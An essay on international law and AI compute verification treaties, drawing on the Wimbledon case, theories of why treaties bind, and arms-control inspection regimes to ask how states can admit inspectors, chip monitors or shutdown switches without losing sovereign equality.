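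The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) concerned a British steamship that a French company had chartered to carry 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores from Salonica to the Polish naval base at Danzig. The ship arrived on 21 March 1921 at the Kiel Canal, which runs through German territory and connects the North Sea with the Baltic. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so the canal's director turned the ship away. The French company waited nine days for diplomacy to work, then ordered the captain to go round Denmark instead.

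Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany did not deny this, but argued that the article could not take away its rights as a neutral. It considered those rights an essential part of sovereignty that no state could give up in advance. It also asked the judges to read any restriction on sovereignty as narrowly as possible.

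The judges rejected the argument by nine votes to three. They agreed that the treaty seriously limited how Germany could use its sovereign rights over the canal, and that this justified reading the text narrowly where it was unclear, but they found Article 380 clear. They held that a promise to do or not do a particular thing restricts the exercise of sovereignty without abandoning it, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They ordered Germany to pay about 140,750 francs for the ship's delay, detour and fuel.

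Sixty years later the International Court of Justice took the same approach to elections, a more internal matter. The United States claimed that Nicaragua had promised to hold free elections. The court found no legally binding promise, but it saw nothing to prevent a state from making one. It reasoned that a state that is free to choose how it consults its people is also "sovereign for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty". If a state can bind itself over elections, it can presumably do so over data centres.

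The *Wimbledon* reply shows that A can promise access, but not that A will be just as sovereign afterwards, since a state can also consent to subordination. The limits of its promise protected Germany's position. Germany had to let ships through, but it still held the canal and could apply reasonable police, customs and health rules there.

Two of the dissents were more protective of the state under the obligation. Anzilotti and the Swiss judge Max Huber thought a state's freedom to protect its security was so essential that judges should not read a doubtful clause as limiting it. The German judge, Schücking, argued in *Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking* (1923) that states with rights over another state's territory must always respect that state's vital interests, even if this sometimes prevents them from using those rights. Crowds in several German towns had already rioted over munitions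 trains, and a ship could not get through the canal's locks without German workers.

An inspected state could make a similar argument during a war, when an inspection of its data centres might help an enemy. Schücking's version of the argument would be risky for a verification treaty, because governments tend to regard advanced AI as a vital interest in peacetime too. It would be safer for A and B to write any wartime exception into the treaty and say how long it lasts.

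### Could a state accept unlimited inspection?

Suppose states A and B agree that each may enter any building in the other that contains a computer, at any time and forever, and copy whatever it finds. Few governments would sign such a treaty, but the example tests how far the *Wimbledon* reasoning goes.

The words "for ever" would not make the agreement invalid. The Permanent Court of International Justice cited the Suez and Panama canals as examples of restrictions that were "partial" but "intended to be perpetual". In a 1903 treaty, Panama permanently gave the United States all the powers that the United States would have had as sovereign of the canal zone, and gave up using them itself. The court cited the canals to show that letting warships through does not make a state less neutral, so the citation is only indirect evidence that the grant was valid, but it does show the kind of arrangement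 that states of the time treated as binding.

The breadth of the agreement is a harder problem, since the agreement is no longer "partial" and the Court was speaking of a promise to perform "a particular act". But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies most of the rules on making and ending treaties, does not list excessive breadth among the grounds of invalidity. Those grounds include error, fraud, corruption, coercion, and conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it, such as the ban on slavery. The most relevant peremptory norm here would be self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status. Inspection alone would not take that right from A's people, although an inspectorate that used its findings to control A's politics might.

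Schücking raised another limit. Soviet Russia was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles, so in his opinion Germany still owed it the duties of a neutral, and no treaty could validly oblige Germany to violate them. Similarly, suppose a data hall in A processes government data for D, a non-party, under an agreement that keeps everyone else out. On Schücking's view, A could not validly promise B's inspectors access to D's servers. Under modern treaty law, both of A's promises are usually valid, and A is responsible to whichever state it breaks its promise to. A would do better to settle the conflict before ratifying, for example by getting D's permission or shielding D's data under managed access.

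So A probably could accept unlimited, permanent inspection. Whether it would remain B's equal depends on what else the treaty allowed. Anzilotti's test is whether a state has come under another's legal authority. B's inspectors would know almost everything about A, but A would pass the test as long as they could not give orders. This suggests that the test permits a great deal. A would fail it if the inspectors could also order A to shut down a data centre, or if B acquired the sort of powers that the United States had in the canal zone. That treaty might also be valid, but it would make A subordinate to B.

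In practice, the treaty's wording would matter more than these outer limits. A court would be unlikely to find an unlimited right to inspect in a vague phrase such as "appropriate access", but A could not rely on a presumption that the phrase should be read narrowly. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan river, the International Court of Justice said that treaty clauses limiting sovereignty over territory do not automatically call for a narrow reading.

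### From signature to duty

Consent to be bound is the act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding on it. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lists signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession, and then allows any other means that the states agree on. For a treaty on compute, A would probably go through the following steps:

1. A's negotiators adopt the text with the other governments. This fixes the wording, but nobody is bound yet.
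2. A's foreign minister signs. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but governments would almost certainly require ratification for something this sensitive. Until A ratifies or makes clear that it will not, Article 18 obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Destroying the records that inspectors would need might do that.
3. A's government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires. A vote in parliament may be necessary at home, but it is not what lawyers mean by ratification internationally.
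4. A ratifies by delivering a formal document to the other parties or to a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A has now consented to be bound.
5. The treaty enters into force on the date or condition that it sets, perhaps 30 days after B has ratified too. A's duty to admit inspectors begins.

The other methods of consent are equally binding. Acceptance and approval are alternative names for ratification that suit some countries' domestic procedures. Accession lets a state join a treaty it did not sign. Two governments can also bind themselves by exchanging letters, so A and B could create a verification right without a signing ceremony. A state may try to exclude particular clauses by attaching a reservation to its consent, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Because a state might use a reservation to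 try to exclude challenge inspections, the drafters would need to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every party to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this principle *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Good faith rules out some kinds of obstruction even if the treaty does not mention them, such as admitting inspectors and then cutting the power to the hall they came to inspect.

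The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law. Its promises to other states are therefore as binding as those of China, which joined in 1997.

A political promise creates no such duty, however formal it looks. In 1979 the leaders of Nicaragua's revolution sent the Organization of American States a plan for a peaceful transition and invited its human rights commission to visit. The United States later accused them of breaking their commitments. The International Court of Justice found nothing in the documents to show that they intended to make a legal commitment. It added that any such commitment would have been to the organisation, and only the organisation could have monitored it. By the same reasoning, a summit statement in which A and B "welcomed" visits to each other's data centres would not oblige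 either state to allow them. If A made a binding promise to an international agency to admit its inspectors, B could not rely on that promise to send its own.

### Permission for a single visit

A government can also let inspectors in without making a treaty. State A might invite state B's experts to spend a day counting the chips in one data centre hall, perhaps to dispel a rumour. A's permission makes the visit lawful when it would otherwise be an unlawful exercise of B's power on A's territory.

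The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 20, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. In an example from the Commission's commentary, a state's permission for another state's commercial aircraft to fly over it would not cover aircraft carrying troops.

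If B's experts enter a second hall on Tuesday, or return on Wednesday, A's invitation no longer covers them. It also matters who invited them. A's foreign minister can normally consent for A, but a site manager who lets the visitors in probably cannot.

Permission of this kind gives B no right to return. A may refuse the next request without breaking any promise, and it may normally end the first visit early, although it should give the experts a reasonable chance to leave. Under a treaty, A agrees in advance to a series of visits and must allow B each one that meets the treaty's conditions. But if the treaty allows inspectors only to count chips and read the power meters, they have no right to copy a model's parameters, just as the experts had no right to enter the second hall.

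The difference matters in negotiations because an invitation commits a government to much less than a treaty does. The inviting government can open its most innocuous site on a day it chooses and decline to open the others. B may learn something from such visits, but it would be unwise to restrain its own developers based on them.

### Why a state cannot change its mind at the gate

The law described so far seems to contain a contradiction. In *Lotus*, the judges said that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". If a state is bound only by its own will, it is not obvious why it cannot withdraw its consent when the inspectors arrive.

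The German jurist Georg Jellinek gave the best-known answer that relies on the state's will alone. In an 1880 book on the legal nature of treaties, he argued that a state becomes bound by limiting itself. States do this at home whenever they pass statutes that their own officials must obey, and those statutes still count as law. A state can limit itself towards other states in the same way.

Jellinek knew that this raised the question of why a state could not lift the limit again. He answered that states have to deal with each other, and a state that wants the benefits of those dealings cannot sensibly also want its promises to mean nothing. It therefore needs a good reason to break one. Later critics, including Kelsen, tended to overstate his absolutism about sovereignty. But he did accept that a rule of international law must give way if observing it would endanger the state's existence.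 A government that believed its survival depended on leading in AI could use that exception to refuse inspectors whenever the matter was serious.

Kelsen objects that no promise can explain why promises bind. State A has to admit the inspectors because it promised to. If it has to keep that promise only because it also promised to keep its promises, then we need a reason for keeping the second promise, and so on without end. The series stops only at a rule that did not come from a promise. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention cannot be that rule, because the Convention is a treaty and binds its parties only if treaties already bind.

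In 1920 Kelsen treated *pacta sunt servanda* as the basic norm of international law, the rule lawyers must presuppose to regard any treaty as binding. He later argued that customary law makes treaties binding, and that lawyers must instead presuppose that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961) without needing a basic norm. He argued that words can create an obligation only if a rule already binds people, or states, to what they say in the proper form.

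Long before any of these theories, people looked for something outside a promise to make it binding, the role Kelsen later gave to his basic norm. Wehberg's *Pacta Sunt Servanda* (1959) reports that the ancient Chaldeans, Egyptians and Chinese believed each side's gods took part in making an agreement and guaranteed it.

Triepel's common will of several states does not avoid this problem. No single state can undo the common will, but a rule about the effect of past agreement is still needed to explain why it binds A after A's own will has changed.

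Kelsen's argument seems to me decisive against the claim that a state's will alone can bind it, but it does not prove that treaties bind. He admitted that a basic norm is an assumption, and a government could refuse to make it. That government could then no longer say that another state had broken a treaty with it, since this complaint also assumes that treaties bind. It could still make threats and bargains, but not make or receive a legal promise.

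This affects what diplomats may mean when they call verification "consensual". A's consent decides whether A has a duty to admit inspectors and what that duty covers. Inspectors do not need A's consent again for each visit, because the duty continues under a general rule that A did not create and cannot repeal on its own. If A insists on approving every visit, it is offering only the kind of permission that Article 20 covers, and B has no right to verify.

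The general rule applies to both states, so it does not place A under B's authority either. B has no more power to change the rule than A does. If A said in April that it no longer agreed to the treaty it had ratified in December, it would be in breach, but B's inspectors would still have no right to force their way in unless the treaty gave them one. If a change of mind were enough to end A's duty, B could end its own duty in the same way, and A would have no legal complaint when B closed its data centres to inspectors too.

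## Who inspects: another state, an international body or the state itself

A treaty can oblige A to admit inspectors without settling what they may do. They might only count the chips, or they might have the power to shut the building down. The parties could also give the job to an international agency or to A's own regulator. Whether A remains B's legal equal depends more on what the inspectors may do than on who sends them.

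### Observing and ordering

People use "inspection" for at least four different powers.

- Observing means collecting facts, for example by counting chips or reading a power meter.
- Reporting means telling the other parties what the observer found, including that A has broken the treaty.
- Ordering means imposing a new duty on A, such as a duty to stop a training run by Friday.
- Enforcing means making A comply through physical or official acts, such as sealing the hall or cutting its power.

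Anzilotti asked whether a state had come under another's legal authority, which depends on the power to give orders and enforce them. An inspector who only observes and reports may learn a great deal about state A but cannot change what A has to do.

Whether an inspector needs A's permission is a separate question, which depends on where the inspector acts. The limit on enforcement jurisdiction covers even mild official acts, and many governments object if a foreign police officer interviews a willing witness on their territory without asking the government first. So an inspector needs permission to count chips in A, even though counting them doesn't change A's duties. An official in Geneva who could order A by email to stop a training run would have far more authority over A than the inspector does, without ever entering its territory.

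A report can also amount to an order. If the treaty obliges A to stop any training run that the inspectors find unlawful, the inspectors decide what A must do, even though they only write reports. They have little discretion if they check a run's operation count against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a lot if they judge whether a model is too dangerous.

### States that inspect each other

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They watched every departing truck to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

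The Votkinsk factory was still lawfully assembling another missile, the SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like one from the SS-20. The Americans therefore had to tell permitted work from forbidden work without halting the factory's work. Inspectors at a data centre would have a similar problem if its operator were allowed to run models for customers but not to train new ones above the threshold.

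The monitors lived at a rival's factory gate for thirteen years, which is about as intrusive as observation can be, but they could not tell the factory's director what to build. If a truck had driven off unchecked, they would have had no right to block the road. They could have protested and reported it to Washington, which could have accused the Soviet Union of a breach. The Soviet monitors in Utah had the same powers, so the arrangement easily passes Anzilotti's test.

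New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, replaced permanent monitors with visits. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The Nuclear Threat Initiative says inspectors could visit nuclear bases at short notice, and a joint commission had to meet at least twice a year to discuss compliance. Only the two countries sat on the commission, so neither could use it to overrule the other.

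Inspection visits under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty on 21 February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No legally binding limits remained, and the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still calling for talks to resume, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*.

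Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. A government may be more willing to accept a limit than to accept inspectors.

The suspension also shows how little an inspecting state can do when the other side refuses inspections. The United States called Russia's refusal a breach and withheld some of its own data in return, but it had no right to enter a Russian base without Russia's consent. Reciprocal inspection keeps the two states equal partly because each can only retaliate, which is also why the arrangement can collapse quickly.

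Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as more states join. If 20 states all had the right to inspect each other, there would be 380 pairs of inspecting and inspected states. Most of those states would also lack experts who could tell a training run from ordinary use.

### Inspectors from an organisation

An international organisation can inspect on behalf of all the parties. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. They are international civil servants, so they are not supposed to take instructions from their home governments.

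The maxim about equals does not cover an international body, so a government that objects to its inspectors might argue instead that nobody may have authority over a state. The usual reply is that an organisation has only the powers its members gave it. The International Court of Justice took this view in 1996, when it held that the World Health Organization could not ask it whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the question fell outside the organisation's task. On this reasoning, an AI inspectorate with a mandate to count chips could not start licensing models on its own initiative.

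Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can force its way into a building or close one. Both can find that a state has broken its obligations, call on it to remedy the breach, suspend some of its membership rights and refer the case to the United Nations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) treats the IAEA as an ambiguous case of enforcement because it only refers violations to the Security Council, which may or may not act.

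The Iranian case shows that the power to inspect and the power to give binding orders can rest with different bodies. In February 2006 the IAEA's board made a political call for Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and reported the matter to the Security Council. In July the Council made the suspension a legally binding demand in Resolution 1696, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Iran had a duty to obey because members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, not because it had agreed to admit inspectors.

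A compute treaty could divide the work in the same way, and C would then give the inspectorate no power to issue orders. But the Council's power would be of limited use against the leading developers, because the United States and China are permanent members and could veto any order to stop a training run.

An international body creates problems that have little to do with legal authority. States with weaker AI industries might use it to learn secrets, as some governments are believed to have done through the IAEA, according to Trager and colleagues. The body might also struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the body borrowed staff from those companies or from a rival government, C would have reason to doubt the inspectors'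 independence, even though their legal powers would be the same.

### What earlier treaties chose

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also counted how often states chose each kind of inspector, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and an institution inspected 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, an institution inspected 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the other party.

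The three researchers see strong precedent here for an AI inspectorate. The figures give some support for that, but they are based on small numbers. If both percentages are shares of the 99 mechanisms, institutions must have done the inspecting in 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 18 of 38 multilateral ones, which is slightly less than half. A treaty contains three mechanisms on average, so one elaborate agreement could also change the totals considerably.

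The work came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. It is useful as a first count, but it cannot show that having many parties caused states to choose institutions. It also does not address whether the United States and China would accept a treaty. For the question of equality, it mainly offers historical evidence that governments that guarded their sovereignty closely still accepted inspectors from rivals and from organisations, often enough that neither practice looks like an exception.

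### Certifying the state's own regulator

A state could also inspect its own companies while outsiders judge how well it does so. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. Each state would adopt rules that met an international minimum, and its own regulator would apply them. In one version, a developer would need a government licence to train a model above 10^24 FLOP, and the operator of a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. The organisation would check that these laws existed and that the state could enforce them.

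The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments supervise aviation and publishes the results. Other governments then decide whether to let airlines from a country with poor supervision land. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* also recommends aviation over nuclear weapons as a model, because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, Trager (2026) says governments could create a similar body within months. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. The body would not require companies to admit international inspectors. Anyone could read American laws and executive orders to check, for example, whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. For facts that are not public, he suggests collecting data from the companies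 that supply computing power and making agreements with leading developers to share information directly.

This design gives outsiders the least authority over the inspected state. Only C's officials would have power over C's data centre, and the organisation would just publish an opinion of their work. The design might not require C to consent to be bound by a treaty. Trager notes that the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering, began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. About 200 jurisdictions have since committed themselves to its standards. A state that ignored such a standard would not break a treaty, but it might lose trade.

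Foreign officials might still visit. Trager and colleagues mention that the US Transportation Security Administration has to inspect foreign airports that send flights to the United States. The host country can refuse, but it may then lose the flights. The Financial Action Task Force's assessors also travel to the countries they assess.

State C's laws show what it requires, but not whether anyone obeys them. A regulator might ignore an unlicensed cluster of 29,000 chips, perhaps because the government owned it. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared inspection to the certificate in a lift. He said the certificate might be less credible if it showed that the building's owner had done the inspection.

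Trager and colleagues partly answer this by letting their organisation monitor companies directly at a state's request, while the state remains responsible for penalties. This would help a small country that lacked experts but wanted to prove its good faith, though it would not help B if C preferred not to ask. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out governments' military and intelligence systems, which probably worry rivals most. Certification largely avoids the sovereignty objection because it gives B no right to verify.

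### Satellites

When B photographs A's data centre from orbit, it is only observing and does not need A's consent. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state owns the space above its territory, and governments have long tolerated each other's satellites. Aircraft are different, because a state has full sovereignty over its airspace. The parties to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 therefore had to consent before others could fly over their territory to take photographs.

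A's consent affects how A responds to monitoring. Without a treaty, A may put a roof over its cooling equipment or disguise the building as a warehouse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that New START obliged each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Some older treaties also banned deliberate concealment.

At least two multilateral treaties include protections for national technical means. Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), which 22 states signed, prohibits both interference and concealment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, also prohibits interference. In the Uppsala data, all 10 clauses against interference and all 7 bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues go too far in concluding that a multilateral AI treaty with such protections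 would be novel. Drafters of a compute treaty with many parties could use the two earlier treaties as models.

Russia's suspension of New START gave some indication of what a state can learn about another's compliance from outside. In January 2025 the US State Department still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. AI training runs would be harder to judge from outside than missile forces.

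### Chips that report to a foreign server

Suppose every advanced chip in B continuously sends a record of its activity to a server in A. This is still observation, because the server only receives data. It is far more extensive than the monitoring at Votkinsk, but Anzilotti did not think a heavy obligation made a state dependent.

Whether A would need B's consent without a treaty is less clear than with satellites, because the chips would take their measurements inside B. States disagree about a similar problem in criminal investigations. Article 32 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) lets police in one party obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. Russia has refused to join the convention, largely because it regards this as a violation of sovereignty. A company in B might similarly accept monitoring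 as a condition of buying the chips. A could argue that the company's agreement was enough, and B could answer that only its government may allow a foreign state to monitor an industry on its territory.

A treaty would avoid this dispute if it specified what data the chips send, who receives the data and how long the recipient may keep it. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt most of the signals from their missile tests, so that each could read the other's. The network that detects nuclear explosions under the test-ban treaty will have 337 facilities when complete, and the host states generally own and operate their stations. B could accept a similar arrangement, in which its own officials maintained the monitors and the data went to an international organisation rather than to A.

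The link would also have to carry data only from the chips to the server. If the chips accepted instructions from the server, even software updates, A might be able to control the chips as well as monitor them.

### A switch in another country

If state A sent a command that disabled chips in state B, it would be compelling B, with much the same result as if an official from A had walked into the data center and cut the power. Most lawyers would probably regard this as unlawful enforcement on B's territory if B had not agreed to it.

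Some doubt remains because A's official never leaves home. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential academic restatement of the law on cyber operations, says that a state can violate another's sovereignty remotely. It counts physical damage as a violation but reports no agreement on exactly when a loss of function is enough. Britain denies that there is a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations and would ask whether A had coercively intervened in B's affairs. Disabling a country's main AI cluster to change its policy might well meet that test too.

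In a similar case in June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way round their safeguards, although no government acted in another's territory. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also describes an 18-day worldwide shutdown.

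The American government gave an American company an order about a service the company controlled. Users in other countries lost the service, but their governments acquired no new legal duties. This was practical dependence, which Anzilotti distinguished from legal dependence. Chips that a company in B has bought and installed there differ because B's law governs them.

The case also suggests that a switch can affect many more people than its user intends. A command aimed at one illegal training run might also stop a hospital's models running on the same chips. B would therefore have to consent to the switch specifically, because a general duty to accept "verification" would not cover a power to disable. The treaty would need to specify who may use the switch, on what evidence and for how long.

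State B's consent would make it lawful for state A to hold a switch that shuts down B's AI chips, but the two states might no longer be equal. If A alone could decide when to use the switch, B would be under A's authority in that respect. Giving B a switch over A's chips would not fully solve this, because each state would then have authority over the other. It would be better to require a second key held by B's own regulator, so that A could request a shutdown but not impose one. The drawback is that B could refuse when the shutdown mattered most.

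### A body that can order a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development. The proposal's summary gives an international network of these institutes "authority to pause development" if the risks are unacceptable. But in the detailed recommendations, the institutes would decide whether a risk was unacceptable, and the states parties would have to make sure that development stopped.

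This division removes the problem of enforcement jurisdiction, because only A's officials would act against a developer in A. But it still gives the institutes power to command, because after their decision A may no longer let its developer continue.

The institutes would also have wide discretion. Chemical weapons inspectors can often check whether a substance is present, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot establish with confidence that a model is safe. An order to pause would therefore rest partly on judgement, and A might sincerely disagree with it.

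Much would depend on who made the judgement, which the recommendations leave open. For the most sensitive tests, an institute might have access only to models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to recognise its results. If A's own institute also made the final decision on A's models, no foreign body would command A. If B's institute could make that decision, A would be under the legal authority of an organ of another state and would fail Anzilotti's test, even though A had ratified the treaty. A majority vote of the whole network would fall between these cases. Kelsen accepted that equal states may agree to obey majority decisions, and A would have a vote, though it could be outvoted.

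Either of the last two arrangements would require A to consent to the power to order a pause as well as to the inspections. The treaty would need to define an unacceptable risk as precisely as the science allows, set a time limit for each pause and give A a way to challenge it.

The institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold. If they lowered it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, A would have to allow inspection of training runs that the treaty did not cover when A ratified it. A would have agreed to the procedure for changing its duties without knowing how extensive they might become.

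## How far consent given in advance reaches

A state that ratifies a treaty on compute knows that inspectors may come, but not which building they will ask to see in five years or what the threshold will be by then. Whether it has agreed to those things depends on which of three acts of consent the treaty requires.

- Consent to the treaty happens once, usually at ratification, and creates the duty to admit inspectors.
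- Consent to a particular visit would be a fresh decision each time somebody asks to enter.
- Consent to later changes means agreeing to new rules, such as a lower compute threshold, after the treaty is in force.

Existing agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons nearly all need the first kind of consent. They differ on the other two.

### Who can stop a visit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and each signs a separate safeguards agreement based on a model, INFCIRC/153. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed points. Paragraph 73 of the model allows the agency to make a special inspection elsewhere if it finds the state's information inadequate. Paragraph 77 requires the two sides to consult at once, and the agency then obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State".

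The state can be overruled despite the apparent veto in those words. A disagreement can go to the IAEA's board or to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. If the board considers access "essential and urgent", paragraph 18 lets it call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which showed how little the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could learn from declared sites. The agency listed the programme among the reasons for reform. The IAEA explains that it could make some of the changes under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others, so its board approved a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each state has to accept the protocol separately. Iran signed one in 2003 but has never ratified it.

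The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", meaning access to places that routine inspections do not reach. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice to visit an undeclared location, but sometimes only two hours' notice at a declared facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* quotes the protocol's rule that the agency may not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At a location that the state never declared, inspectors must first take environmental samples, and they may look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring site or some other means instead.

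The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no veto. Under Article IX, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and that member must permit it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The two states concerned do not vote, so if both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object. Twelve hours leaves little time to get instructions from a distant capital, and a member that does not vote in effect helps the inspection go ahead.

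The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reverses this default by requiring at least 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection within 96 hours. The states concerned again have no vote, so if both are on the council, 20 of the remaining 49 members can block the inspection by staying away. The request must also rest on data from the monitoring network or from national technical means, so a tip from a spy is not enough on its own. Inspectors already in the country need a new majority vote of the council before they may drill.

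The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers set a timetable for undeclared sites, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* reproduces:

1. The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran for clarification. This stage has no time limit.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it requests access. The two sides have 14 days to agree on access or on another way of settling the question.
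3. If they fail, a Joint Commission of eight members has up to 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least five votes.
4. Iran has 3 more days to do it.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, settling a dispute over inspectors' access to a site could take up to 24 days. Iran had a vote on the commission that decided these disputes, but Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision unless a Western member voted with them. Only the IAEA could start the process. A government that suspected Iran had to persuade the agency first, according to the Israeli think tank INSS. The United States regarded the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, and left it in 2018.

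### What a request adds to the duty

The argument against inspection left open whether B, by naming a building in C, creates a new duty for C or chooses where C performs an existing one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, B only chooses the place, because C's duty to permit inspections covers every building in its territory from the day the convention binds it. Similarly, a borrower who has promised to repay on demand owes the money before the lender asks for it.

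Whether advance consent covers a special inspection is less clear. A state could argue that it promised only to consult, and that its duty to open a particular site arises when the board calls for access. On that reading, the board creates an obligation, but under a procedure the state accepted and only for a purpose the agreement defines.

The chemical convention also bars nationals of the requesting state from the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees, and a refusal goes into the final report. The inspected state can therefore refuse some people, but not the visit itself. If the council later finds that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the requesting state pay towards the cost.

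So a state can consent in advance to inspection anywhere without placing itself under a rival's authority, and the United States, Russia and China have all ratified a treaty that requires such consent. How they would behave if inspectors came is untested because, as far as is publicly known, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has accused several members of breaches without requesting one. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, which obliges a member to answer within ten days, but none of them then requested an inspection.

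An accuser may decide not to request an inspection because it may have to reveal how it knows about the site, its target may retaliate with a request of its own, and inspectors who find nothing will seem to have cleared the accused. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness for a challenge inspection, after several review conferences had asked it to stay ready. No state has used the right to request one in almost thirty years. The right may still deter some cheating, but it is poor evidence that a great power would open a secret data centre within five days.

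### Managed access

Governments agreed to inspection at any site partly because they kept control over what inspectors would see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets an inspected state remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. It may also ask inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random and enter only those.

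In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation. It might lift a corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use national security to conceal a violation.

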